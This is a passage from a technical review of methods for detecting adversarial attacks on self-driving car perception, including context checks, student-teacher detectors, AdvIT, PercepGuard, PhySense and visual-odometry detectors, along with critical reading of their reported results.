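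All these attacks were designed to spoil as much of the image as possible. Someone who wants a car to overlook one pedestrian needs to change far less, and the score is poorly suited to detecting that. Suppose each network would normally find the same 20 objects, and an attack hides one of them, a pedestrian, from the object detector. C is then 38/39, or about 0.97, higher than the clean average of 0.91. If the attack hides the pedestrian from both networks, C is exactly 1. A separate score for each object or region of the image would help if the attack fools only the detector, but not if it fools both networks.

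Scenes with few objects cause the opposite problem. If each network finds one object, C can only be 0 or 1. A distant car that only one of them detects gives a genuine image a score of 0. When neither network finds anything, C is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Chen and colleagues don't say how the check should treat such a frame. Accepting it would let through an attack that erases every object from both networks' answers, but flagging it would raise a false alarm on every empty road.

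### Matching edges

An earlier check compares edges instead of counting objects. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a single network with a shared first part and two outputs, the distance to each pixel and the pixel's class. The border of a car should appear as an edge in the photograph, a jump in distance and a change of class. The check extracts the edges from all three and measures how similar each pair of edge maps is. It flags the image if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds.

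Because every pixel has a distance and a class, this check can give a score even for an empty road. But genuine scenes also contain edges that don't match. For example, a shadow on the road makes an edge in the photograph but none in the distance map. To make the edges match more often in genuine images, Klingner and colleagues penalised mismatches during training, though they recognised that this might not be best for the network's ordinary accuracy.

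They set the thresholds on clean images for a 5% false positive rate. The check then detected up to 100% of attacked images, depending on the attack's strength. They made their design choices on KITTI, a collection of driving images, and tested the result unchanged on another collection, Cityscapes. They trained the class output on labelled pixels and the distance output on consecutive video frames without distance labels.

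Klingner and colleagues also designed an attack on both outputs and the check together. The check uses the final class of each pixel, which jumps abruptly from one value to another, so an attacker can't compute how a slight change to the image would affect the score. Their attack instead uses the class probabilities, which vary smoothly. They argue that the attack is still difficult because each adjustment that improves the match may also change the outputs that the edges have to match.

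Chen and colleagues suspect that the edge check would work poorly against attacks confined to a small region, because it compares whole edge maps. Their own score has a similar weakness in busy scenes, as the pedestrian example shows.

*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) describes a more recent detector for segmentation, which uses a supervised classifier to separate clean from attacked images instead of comparing several networks' answers. Under the fast gradient sign method, a segmentation network's mean intersection over union fell from 1.00 to 0.48 at attack strength 0.02, and to 0.10 at strength 0.10. The paper reports neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate, so readers can't judge how well the detector works.

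### Checking whether the objects belong together

A stop sign usually stands near a junction, with a stop line or a zebra crossing close by. If a network misclassifies it as a speed limit sign, that label doesn't fit the surroundings. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a detector called SCEME on this idea. It works with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes many regions of the image and then classifies each one.

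For every region, SCEME builds a profile of the region's appearance and its relation to other regions on the same object, other objects, the background and the whole scene. Each class has its own auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, trained on the usual profiles for that class. If an attack makes Faster R-CNN classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, SCEME passes the profile to the auto-encoder for speed limit signs. That auto-encoder rebuilds the profile badly because it learned from signs in other settings. SCEME flags any region with a large enough rebuilding error.

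Li and colleagues report AUCs above 0.95 for SCEME in most cases on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two standard datasets of everyday photographs. Training SCEME requires labelled boxes and object names but no attacked images. SCEME uses the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so it needs retraining whenever that network changes.

Several of the same researchers then removed this dependence with SCENE-BERT, described in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021). SCENE-BERT uses only the list of objects that a network detects. It divides the image into a grid of nine cells and writes each object as a "word" that combines its cell and name, such as an elephant in cell 5 or a truck in cell 8. These words form a sentence, and a language model trained on many such sentences learns to predict a missing word from the others.

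SCENE-BERT hides one object at a time and measures the language model's confidence in the object that was reported there. The lowest confidence is the image's score. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the check accepts a bus with a traffic signal and flags a bus with a toothbrush. The language model never receives the pixels, so an attacker can influence it only by changing the list of objects.

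Yin and colleagues tested attacks that rename an object, hide one or invent one. With Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, SCENE-BERT's AUCs were 0.88 for renamed objects, 0.74 for hidden ones and 0.88 for invented ones. SCEME's were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.87. SCEME's richer description of the surroundings helped most with hidden objects, which leave no out-of-place word for SCENE-BERT to detect. On MS COCO, whose images contain 7.7 objects on average, SCENE-BERT's AUC for hidden objects was 0.55, little better than guessing. Feature squeezing, which the researchers adapted to object detection, reached 0.74.

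The failures that the researchers describe are easy to understand:

- An attack renamed a person as a horse. Another person was in the picture, and people often appear with horses, so the check passed it.
- An attack renamed a keyboard as a laptop beside another laptop, which is also an ordinary combination.
- A bus renamed as a car fits almost any street.
- A genuine photograph showed a boat near a cow. The language model had rarely or never met that pair, and the check raised a false alarm.

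Yin and colleagues argue that errors that fit the scene tend to be less dangerous, because a car will avoid hitting a bus even if it mistakes the bus for another car. This is reasonable for mislabeled vehicles but not for hidden objects, since hiding one person in a group hardly changes the context and could be fatal. An attacker can also choose the wrong answer in advance, and *ADC* (2021) soon presented attacks on object detectors that evade context checks.

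Context checks need at least one other object in the image. Yin and colleagues left out images with a single object because these give SCENE-BERT no other object names to use as context. They trained the language model on the correct object names in the two collections. They could instead train it on an object detector's output for clean images, which would require no labels beyond those used for the detector.

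### Students that imitate a teacher

Networks can also be trained so that their features differ more when an image has been attacked. Rojas's Leiden University thesis, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (2025), adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. The protected classifier is the teacher. Ten smaller networks, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's internal features, but only on clean images. An attack pushes the teacher's features to unusual values that the students have not learned to reproduce, so the difference between the teacher's features and the students' grows.

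At each position in the image, the teacher produces a list of numbers T and student n produces a list Sₙ. With M students whose average is S̄, the detector computes

e = (1/M) Σₙ ‖Sₙ − T‖² and v = (1/M) Σₙ ‖Sₙ − S̄‖².

The first number, e, measures how far the students' answers are from the teacher's, and the second, v, measures how far they are from one another. To put both on the same scale, the detector subtracts each number's average on clean images and divides by its standard deviation on those images. It then adds the two and averages the sum over the image.

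The students have a simpler design than the teacher, and each of their outputs depends on only a small patch of the image. Rojas suspects that students with the same design as the teacher might learn to copy it too well, even on attacked images.

Training the students requires no labels, although the teacher learned from labelled images. However, Rojas picked the best version of the students using images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, so labelled attacks influenced the published detector. He says this step isn't essential and the choice of attack should matter little.

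He measured detection by the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, counting only false positive rates up to 20%. A perfect detector scores 0.200 and random guessing scores 0.020. The figures below are for projected gradient descent attacks. For comparison, they include the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class and is trained on attacked images to combine these measurements.

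| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy at strength 8/255 | 99.1% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Students and teacher at 8/255 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| Students and teacher at 32/255 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.068 |
| Mahalanobis detector at 8/255 | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.154 |

On handwritten digits, the detector detects changes too small to reduce the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet, it does hardly better than chance against an attack at 8/255, which makes the classifier wrong on every image. Rojas attributes this to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes the teacher harder to imitate. He expects larger students to do better but had too little computing power to try them.

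Rojas also attacked the classifier and the detector together, allowing changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and setting the detector to flag 10% of clean images. The attack failed on MNIST against all the detectors he tried. This may be partly because digits are hard to attack at that strength, since the classifier alone still got 96% right at 16/255, about 0.06. On SVHN, the attack got past both the classifier and the students about 20% of the time, but succeeded almost every time against the other detectors. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it mostly succeeded against every detector.

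The result on SVHN is the most promising, but the attack used only 20 steps and a single starting point. Rojas accepts that more steps might raise the attack's success rate but calls a longer search impractical, because trying all 12 settings of the attack on one image already took about 100 seconds on one graphics card. That time matters to a researcher testing thousands of images, but an attacker who needs only one image could run the search overnight.

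## Checking video frames and object motion over time

An attacker usually has to fool a car's camera for several frames in a row to make the car brake or swerve, because driving software combines detections from successive frames before acting on them. An attack detector can therefore check whether a model's output for the current frame fits the frames just before it, and whether an object moves as objects of its class normally do.

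### Predicting the current frame

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, applied to time the idea that they had earlier applied to overlapping patches of a single street image. Their detector, AdvIT, compares neighbouring frames of a video:

1. Estimate the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. Move the pixels of the earlier frame along this flow, with a little random noise added to the movements. The result is a predicted version of the current frame.
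3. Run the protected model on the predicted frame and on the real one.
4. Measure how well the two outputs agree, and flag the real frame if the agreement is too low.

The detector can repeat these steps with several earlier frames and combine the results.

All the colours in the predicted frame come from the earlier frame, and the current frame affects only where they go. If an attacker has altered only the current frame, the altered pixels don't appear in the predicted frame, so the model gives its normal output for the predicted frame and a different one for the current frame. If the attacker has altered every frame separately, the earlier frame is altered too. But that alteration was fitted to the earlier frame's exact pixels, and moving and blending them usually spoils it.

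The measure of agreement depends on the model's task. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so the detector can compare the two label maps, for example with the mean intersection over union used for overlapping patches. For object detection, AdvIT matches each box in the predicted frame with the box in the real frame that overlaps it most, computes their intersection over union, and averages the results over all the predicted frame's boxes. If the predicted frame has two boxes, with values of 0.9 and 0.7, the agreement is 0.8.

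This measure ignores the class labels on the boxes, so an attack that changes "car" to "person" without moving the box would leave the score unchanged. An attack that adds invented objects to the real frame would also leave it unchanged, because every box in the predicted frame would still have a match. An attack that removes an object should lower the score, since the object's box in the predicted frame would then have no match.

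Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT against DAG and Houdini, the attack algorithms they had also used against their patch check. The segmentation attacks were designed to produce label maps that spelled out "ICCV 2019", consisted of 19 stripes, or swapped every class for another. Other attacks were designed to produce wrong outputs in object detection and in human pose estimation, where a model locates a person's joints. When AdvIT used one earlier frame, its AUC was 1.00 in every segmentation test and at least 0.97 in the pose and detection tests. With five earlier frames, it was 1.00 in every test, whether those frames were clean or separately attacked.

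Stronger attacks were harder to detect, mainly in object detection. Raising the limit on the alteration from 2 to 32, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, lowered the AUC for object detection with one earlier frame from 0.98 to 0.84. With five earlier frames, the AUC at the higher limit was 0.95. For pose estimation, the AUC with one earlier frame fell only from 0.98 to 0.96, and for segmentation it stayed at 1.00. The paper's summary gives a detection rate above 95%, but these detailed results are AUCs and don't include a false positive rate at a working threshold.

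The predicted frame doesn't have to be accurate. Detection on segmentation stayed at 100% even when noise added to the flow more than tripled the prediction error. Speed may be more of a problem, because a check takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds depending on the task. A camera recording 30 frames a second would capture 12 new frames during the slowest check.

The researchers also designed an adaptive attack, which searches for an alteration that produces the wrong answer in both the real frame and the predicted frames. It averages over 30 random draws of the noise so that the alteration doesn't depend on any one draw. Detection stayed almost the same. But this attack alters only the current frame. It can affect the predicted frames only by distorting the estimated flow, which moves pixels from earlier frames without changing their colour. The test doesn't cover an attacker who designs alterations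 for all the frames together.

### When the alteration moves with the object

A printed patch gives an attacker that kind of control without any access to the video. If the attacker sticks it on the back of a van, every frame shows the same pattern in the same place on the van. The optical flow tracks the pattern along with the van, so the predicted frame reproduces the patched van almost perfectly. The model then makes the same mistake on the predicted and actual frames, so AdvIT detects no inconsistency.

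Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) make this argument against AdvIT in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, but AdvIT was not one of the two detectors they tested for comparison. The argument follows from how AdvIT makes the predicted frame, and adding more earlier frames would not help, since they all show the patch. The random noise in the flow might disturb a delicate pattern, but attackers design printed patches to survive changes in distance, angle and lighting, which are usually much larger than the noise.

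### Recognising an object by its movement

Man and colleagues built PercepGuard to detect attacks on the object detector in a driving system. A tracking program links the boxes that the object detector draws around the same object in successive frames. PercepGuard predicts the object's class from this sequence of boxes alone and raises an alarm if its prediction differs from the object detector's. An adversarial patch may make the object detector classify a car as a person, but the boxes will still be wide and move like a car's.

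Each box is a list of four numbers, b = (x, y, h, w), which give its centre, height and width. A recurrent neural network, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, keeps a summary g of everything it has read so far. For each new box it computes

gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁),

where R is the same learned function at every step. A final layer turns the latest summary into a probability for each class. PercepGuard takes the most probable class, c′, and raises an alarm if c′ ≠ c, where c is the object detector's answer. The network updates one summary per object instead of rereading the whole sequence, so each new frame adds little computation.

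Man and colleagues trained the network on boxes from BDD100K, the driving-video collection also used for the patch and mask checks. They used five of the ten categories that people had assigned to its tracked objects: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. PercepGuard therefore needs class labels for its training data, as the object detector does, but no examples of attacks. It also has no threshold to tune, because the alarm depends only on whether two class names match.

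On genuine videos, the network's answer was right for 95% of objects, a false positive rate of 5% per object. If a street scene contains ten tracked objects and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The network needed only four or five frames to reach this accuracy. Man and colleagues say five frames take 0.17 seconds with a camera that records 30 frames a second. Their test videos have only five frames a second, though, so five frames cover about a second of driving. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, and the experiment doesn't show whether that much movement would be enough.

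The main attack tried to make the object detector classify a car as a person, which could cause the car behind to brake hard on a motorway. The researchers added computer-generated patches of three sizes to video frames measuring 416 by 416 pixels. Some attackers knew nothing about PercepGuard, while others had full knowledge of it and added a term to their search that rewarded bounding boxes PercepGuard would also classify as a person's.

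| Patch size in pixels | Flagged, attacker unaware of PercepGuard | Flagged, adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacks that fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

The last column counts every attempt, including those that failed to fool the object detector. The largest patch would cover the whole back of most cars in these videos, so the attack in the bottom row is unusually conspicuous.

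### Adding the car's own speed

The adaptive attacks worked by changing the shape of the boxes. Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 30 miles an hour. In the rear car's camera, the front car hardly moves. A patch that makes the front car's box tall and narrow produces a sequence that could also come from a pedestrian seen by a stationary car. If the network also receives the rear car's speed, it can rule out a pedestrian, who would have to run at 30 miles an hour to stay the same distance ahead.

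Man and colleagues therefore added the car's velocity and the object's velocity relative to the car, each as three numbers, so every frame supplied ten numbers instead of four. BDD100K lacked the data they needed, so they made 1,000 videos with Carla, a driving simulator. With the largest patches, this version of PercepGuard flagged 99.4% of adaptive attacks.

Man and colleagues compare that figure with the 85.7% in the table and attribute the difference to the added velocities. But the videos also changed, from real roads with five classes to simulated roads with three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the velocities. The summary also combines rates from different videos. The 99% true positive rate comes from the simulated videos, where about 8% of genuine objects raised a false alarm when the boxes came from the object detector. Man and colleagues attribute these false alarms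 to the object detector, which was trained on real photographs. The 5% false positive rate comes from the real videos, where the defense caught 85.7% of adaptive attacks with the largest patch.

A further experiment supports their explanation better because it stays within the simulator. PercepGuard flagged 97.9% of attacks when the attacker could also falsify the relative velocity, 85.3% when he could falsify the car's own velocity instead, and 72.7% when he could falsify both. Relative velocity adds little because a box already grows as its object approaches. The car's own velocity is harder to work out from the boxes. It is also harder to falsify, since known attacks on speed sensors require equipment within a few centimetres of them.

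The researchers then used a monitor or a projector to display patches on a real moving vehicle. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%, including adaptive ones. With so few trials, a true rate of about 85% could also have produced this result.

PercepGuard checks only for wrong classes. If an attack hides a pedestrian completely, there is no sequence of boxes to classify.

### Later tests of PercepGuard

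Other researchers have since tested PercepGuard in their own settings, and most got worse results. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, tested it alongside a rival detector they had built. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of their attacks, close to the original figures, but its false positive rate was 23.3%. They had attacked vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and PercepGuard often classified the last two as vehicles. A network with this bias performs very well when every attack disguises a car as a person, and the problem appears only when it is tested on genuine pedestrians and cyclists.

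Yu and colleagues suggest that some of these errors occur because a patch on a moving object often fails in some frames, which leaves gaps in the sequence of boxes. The object then seems to jump from one place to the next, and PercepGuard mistakes a cyclist for something faster.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that PercepGuard found anomalies in 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The bounding boxes came from a laser scanner instead of a camera, and the attack shifted a parked car's boxes slightly without trying to change its class. PercepGuard compares two class names, so it could not detect the attack if both were still "car".

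Lou and colleagues proposed a different motion check for these scenes. A car's speed, wheelbase and maximum steering angle limit how far it can turn between two frames. Their check flags a scene if the change in measured heading exceeds this limit in at least two frames. It detected 178 of the 400 scenes (44.5%). They ran it only on attacked scenes, so the result doesn't show how often measurement errors on a genuine car would trigger it.

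PercepGuard's lowest detection rate against attackers who had prepared for it came from a 2025 test on drones that follow a person. Averaged over four tracking programs, it flagged 60.7% of attacks that didn't account for it and 2.8% of those that did. It also flagged 0.7% of genuine sequences, only about two percentage points less than the rate for prepared attacks. The test used only the last ten bounding boxes of a single tracked person, with no information about the drone's own speed, and the attacks didn't depend on changing the person's class.

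The original figures are therefore a fair guide only for attacks that make a car look like something else. The tests on parked cars and drones used attacks that PercepGuard was not designed to catch, and they show that an attacker can cause harm while keeping an object's class consistent with its movement. The false positive rate that Yu and colleagues reported is more troubling because it comes from the task PercepGuard was built for, although they had a competing detector to promote.

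### Why stationary objects are difficult

A parked car or a traffic sign moves in the image only because the camera does, and this movement contains almost no information about what the object is. In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance Z appears with the height

h = f × H / Z,

where f is a constant of the lens. If the camera approaches at speed v, the box grows at the relative rate

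(dh/dt) / h = v / Z.

H cancels out, so the growth depends only on the camera's speed and the object's distance. Suppose a camera is moving at 10 metres a second towards a parked car and a stop sign, both 40 metres away. A second later, both are 30 metres away and their boxes have grown by a third. Someone who knew the camera's speed could tell that the objects are stationary, but not which one is the sign. If the camera has stopped at a red light, the boxes don't change.

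That leaves the box's shape and position, which may be enough to tell a parked car from a person standing at the kerb. But an attacker can sometimes alter the box's shape, as the adaptive attacks on PercepGuard did. Shape and position also don't help tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, since both may have similar boxes and stand on similar poles. In the simulated videos, Man and colleagues put all traffic signs in one class, so PercepGuard could not have detected the sticker attack on the stop sign. They cite other researchers' work that instead checks a sign's fixed attributes, such as whether a supposed stop sign has eight sides.

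### Combining size, texture and behaviour

PhySense, the detector that Yu and colleagues built, uses two cues that don't require movement and two that do. It first runs a network that estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera image, then collects the following evidence:

- **Size.** PhySense looks up how often each class has a given length, width and height in existing driving data. If 900 of the 1,000 recorded objects between four and five metres long are cars, an object of that length is a car with probability 0.9.
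- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions of the object's surface and classifies the patterns in them, since metal and clothing look different close up.
- **Behaviour.** A recurrent network reads the object's position, speed, acceleration and size over time and recognises actions such as turning left. Simple physical rules then remove impossible answers.
- **Interactions.** Other rules look for reactions between nearby objects. A driver who follows a patched car will still match its speed and keep a distance, whatever the object detector calls it.

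PhySense combines this evidence in a graph, with a node for each object and an edge between any two that interact. It looks for the set of class names y that gives the highest total

Σₖ [ Σ_f p(yₖ | f) + Σ_b p_b(k) × w₁(yₖ) + Σⱼ I(k, j) × w₂(yₖ, yⱼ) ].

For each object k, the first term adds the probabilities from size and texture. The second adds the probabilities of behaviours that fit the class, multiplied by a learned weight. In the third, I(k, j) is 1 if objects k and j interact and 0 otherwise, and the weight w₂ depends on the classes of both objects. PhySense raises an alarm if the class it chooses differs from the object detector's, and gives its own class as a correction.

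Building all this requires many labels, though none mark attacks. Besides class names and three-dimensional boxes, the training data included 13,857 labelled behaviours. Three people worked out the categories by watching traffic animations and discussing them until they agreed.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two collections of real driving data, nuScenes and KITTI, and on simulated videos from Carla. It flagged at least 99.6% of the attacked sequences in each dataset and supplied the right class for at least 98%. The false positive rate was about 5% on nuScenes and Carla and zero on KITTI. In many of the errors, PhySense confused cars with trucks, which rarely matters to a driver. The paper also lists a false negative rate of more than 5% for nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate above 99%.

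The tests used only sequences that the object detector classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards, a selection similar to Drenkow and colleagues'. The results therefore exclude any false alarms that the object detector's ordinary mistakes would cause.

To find out which cues mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and retrained the system. With all four, it corrected 98.3% of the wrong classes. Without interactions the figure fell to 88.6%, without texture to 87.0%, without behaviour to 83.3% and without size to 70.2%. Size therefore mattered most, and it is as readily available for a parked car as for a moving one. However, it wouldn't distinguish between traffic signs of the same size, and the tests covered only bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks.

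PhySense takes 0.037 seconds per input on average, several times faster than AdvIT at its slowest. In a simulator, the delay moved a car's path by less than three centimetres on average. The researchers also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3 and attacked other vehicles with printed patches, screens and a projector. PhySense did slightly worse on these recordings than on the existing data, mainly because passing objects sometimes blocked the view. In daylight, the screens and the projector often failed to fool even the object detector, so the researchers tested those attacks in the dark or indoors.

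Yu and colleagues tested PhySense against three adaptive attacks. The first tried to disrupt the texture and behaviour cues, and 12.0% of its patterns got past PhySense at least once. The second guided its search using only the final outputs of PhySense and the object detector, and 7.0% of its patterns succeeded. The third targeted PhySense's shortcut of reusing class names from earlier frames, and it never succeeded.

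These rates are low partly because the researchers had difficulty searching for effective patterns. Some parts of PhySense prevent an attacker from calculating how a small change in the image would affect the result, so the researchers had to breed and select patterns by trial and error. They acknowledge that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better. The first attack also left out size, the cue whose removal did the most damage. PhySense estimates size with a learned network that processes the same camera image, and a patch designed to mislead that network might work better than any they tried.

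### Joining appearance and motion in one network

PercepGuard and PhySense process appearance and movement separately and compare the results at the end. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) instead describes a network that uses each object's movement to adjust how it processes the object's appearance. The network receives the object detector's internal features along with the object's position, size, velocity and acceleration, and it separates the movement into slow trends and rapid jitter. It uses the jitter, which tracking programs usually treat as noise, as evidence of an attack, because a patch whose effect varies from frame to frame can make the object's bounding box shake.

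It then produces two lists of class probabilities, P from movement and Q from appearance, and measures the conflict between them as

E = Σᵢ Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ) + Σᵢ Qᵢ × log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ).

E is zero when the lists are identical. If appearance gives probabilities of 0.9 for "person" and 0.1 for "car", and movement gives 0.8 and 0.2, E is about 0.08. If movement gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, E is about 3.5. When E exceeds a threshold, the system uses the answer from movement instead of the one from appearance. Unlike PercepGuard's comparison of two names, this score lets the builders choose how much disagreement to tolerate.

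On nuScenes, the method corrected the class of 92.1% of attacked objects, compared with 86.5% for the earlier approach it was designed to improve on, and cut computing time from 42 to 19 milliseconds. The rate was just over 71% when the researchers attached the network to object detectors it had not been trained with, and 72.4% against adaptive attackers. These figures measure correction, which is harder than detection, so they aren't directly comparable with PercepGuard's 99%.

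When movement can overrule appearance, the system might replace a correct name with a wrong one, because heavy rain, a distant object or a partly blocked view can also make a box shake. This risk is probably greatest for stationary objects, where the network relies mostly on estimated size.

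## Tracking scene points, and the failure in static and textureless scenes

A box around a car gives a detector four numbers per frame. The same frame may contain a thousand or more keypoints, such as the corners of windows and road markings. In a rigid scene, all of them must shift in a way that fits a single movement of the camera. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, used this geometry to detect attacks on a self-driving car's sensors. Xu, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, then extended the method to other robots. Visual odometry means estimating a camera's own movement from its images. (Yuan Xu led both projects. Feature squeezing was the work of a different Xu.)

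Both detectors cover attacks that alter images, send false satellite signals to make a car miscalculate its position, or disturb its motion sensors with sound. In each case, the detector tests whether the driving software's estimates fit the camera's images.

### From keypoints to an error

Mur-Artal, Montiel and Tardós (2015), in *ORB-SLAM*, presented the program from which both detectors borrow most of their machinery. It works out a camera's path while building a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. The detectors use it as follows:

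1. Find keypoints. The program compares each pixel with a ring of 16 pixels around it, at a radius of three pixels. In PhyScout, a pixel is a keypoint if 12 consecutive pixels on the ring differ from it in brightness by more than a threshold such as 20%. The program also stores a 256-bit description of the pixel's surroundings, so that it can find the same point in another frame.
2. Triangulate them. Two frames taken from different places give two lines of sight to the same point. The lines cross at the point's position in space, which the program stores as a map point.
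3. Predict where each map point should appear in the current frame, given the camera's estimated movement.
4. Match each prediction with a nearby keypoint that has a similar description.
5. Adjust the camera's estimated position to bring the pairs as close together as possible, and average the error that remains.

The prediction uses the standard projection formula for a camera. A point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at

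mₓ = fₓ × X/Z + cₓ and m_y = f_y × Y/Z + c_y,

where fₓ and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels and (cₓ, c_y) is the optical centre of the image. Suppose fₓ is 1,000, cₓ is 640 and a window corner is 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead. It appears in column 740. If false sensor data make the software estimate that the car has slid 0.2 metres to the left, the predicted corner is 2.2 metres to the right and appears in column 750. The real corner is still in column 740, so the error is 10 pixels.

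The last step could in principle undo the attack by moving the estimated position back to the true one. But Xu, Deng and Zhang explain that a false movement pairs predictions with the wrong keypoints, and adjusting the position to fit these wrong pairs typically leaves a large error.

PhyScout also discards unreliable map points. It keeps a point only if more than two frames have captured it and the program has matched it in more than a quarter of the frames where it should be visible.

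As published, PhyScout is not fully label-free. Its geometry needs no training, but the object detector that supplies boxes and class names was trained on labelled images. The researchers also used known attacks to choose the alarm thresholds. They ran each attack in five settings, with five normal and five attacked runs in each, and picked values that separated normal runs from attacked ones.

### The alarm rules

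The 2025 detector computes a global error e_G over the whole frame and a local error e_L inside each object's box. It has four rules:

| Attack | Condition for an alarm |
|---|---|
| False motion | e_G > 40 |
| False position | e_G < 20, and the reported position jumps by more than 20 |
| Hidden object | e_L < 20, and the object's box disappears |
| Changed class | e_L < 20, and the object's class name changes |

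Only the first rule treats a large error as a sign of attack. The others flag a sudden change in the software's output while the images continue smoothly. If the reported position jumps to the next street but the same buildings keep sliding by, the position is probably false. If the box around a car vanishes but the car's corners are still where the program predicted, the car is probably still there.

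The table follows the text of the 2025 paper where it differs from the paper's formulas and plots. In the text, the rule for false position requires a jump larger than the threshold, but the printed formula requires a smaller one and would raise an alarm whenever the car was driving normally. The plots for the two object rules show a threshold of 10, as in PhyScout, while the text gives 20. The choice made no difference in the plotted runs because the local error was far below both values. Neither paper states the unit of the error.

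PhyScout's fifth rule checks for invented obstacles. It moves the map points inside the reported box to the distance the software reports for the obstacle. If the points really belong to a distant kerb, their predicted positions will be wrong and the local error will rise above 10.

### What the tests measured

Most of the tests took place in Carla, the driving simulator also used for PercepGuard, with Apollo 7.0 as the driving software. The researchers did not spoof a simulated satellite receiver or print a simulated patch. They intercepted messages between parts of Apollo and overwrote them:

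- For false position, they set the car's x-coordinate to 1 for ten frames.
- For false motion, they added 0.2 to its y-coordinate frame by frame over ten frames.
- For a hidden obstacle, they moved its reported coordinates to (999, 999).
- For a changed class, they replaced "car" with "bird".

The errors rose clearly in both runs. The measured jump went from 4 to 60 in the false-position run, and the global error reached 132 in the false-motion run. Xu, Deng and colleagues argue that overwriting messages makes the test harder because the false data are steadier than a real attack could produce. This is plausible for the two global rules, but overwriting probably makes detection easier for the object rules, because the output changes cleanly at a chosen frame and the camera images stay intact. The researchers acknowledge that a physical object could alter the keypoints, and that their error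 measure needs more testing outside the simulator.

The 2025 paper compares its detector with PercepGuard and with DetectorGuard, an earlier defence against patches that hide objects:

| Detector | Attacks tested | Detected without fog | Detected in fog | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual odometry | All four | 99.5% | 0% | 64–82 ms |
| PercepGuard | Changed class | 99% | 0% | 435 ms |
| DetectorGuard | Hidden object | 74% | 0% | 119 ms |

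It is unclear how many runs produced the 99.5%. Xu, Deng and Zhang describe ten simulations for each combination of attack and weather, and they seem to list two kinds of weather without fog. That would make 80 runs, in which a single miss would give 98.75%, below the reported figure.

They attribute the failure in fog to the object detector's boxes flickering on and off and to the program finding fewer usable keypoints. The loss of keypoints follows from the 20% brightness test. Suppose a dark pixel has brightness 100 and its neighbours 150, a difference of 50%. If fog replaces 80% of the light from the scene with a uniform grey of 200, the values become 180 and 190. The difference is now under 6%, so the pixel no longer counts as a keypoint. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the flickering boxes.

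False alarms appeared on highways. At higher speeds, fewer map points stayed in view long enough to become stable, the program made more wrong matches, and the false-motion rule fired. The paper doesn't give a false positive rate, so readers can't weigh the 99.5% against one.

The 2025 paper's physical evidence is two trials with a small wheeled robot. In one, a patch on an indoor door hid an obstacle, and in the other, a patch made a stop sign register as a sports ball. The detector detected both attacks. PhyScout had a larger physical test, in which a robot drove at 1 metre a second towards stop signs 5 metres away, at three angles. Some signs were ordinary and others had an adversarial pattern. PhyScout detected every adversarial sign and raised no false alarms on ordinary ones. The PhyScout paper gives the number of trials as twenty in one place and ten in another.

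### Why a printed patch passes the geometric test

A printed patch is part of the scene, so its corners are real keypoints at a real distance. As the camera approaches, they move as the projection formula predicts and the local error stays low, just as AdvIT's predicted frame reproduces a patched van. Xu, Deng and Zhang likewise describe the patch in their robot trials as "a single entity with the environment". They count this as a strength because their object rules require a low error.

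But this means the geometry provides no evidence of the attack. A clean stop sign and a patched one give the same low error, so the alarm depends entirely on the class name changing or the box disappearing. If a patch makes the object detector label the sign "sports ball" in every frame from the first detection, the class never changes and the rule raises no alarm. The rule also misses a patch that hides the sign from the start, because there was never a box to disappear.

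The class rule can therefore catch only attacks that fail some of the time. Many do, since published attacks are sensitive to distance and angle and tend to work in bursts, and PhyScout's design relies on this. Even the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues failed in some frames, so the output would probably have changed at least once during the approach to the sign. The rule is weakest against the most reliable patches. In the plots of the two robot trials, the output is correct until frame 50 and wrong afterwards, so neither trial tests a patch that works from the first frame.

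The rule also doesn't show which of two labels is right. An ordinary object detector may label a distant van as a car, then change the label to van when it is 30 metres away. The class changes while the error stays low, so the rule raises an alarm.

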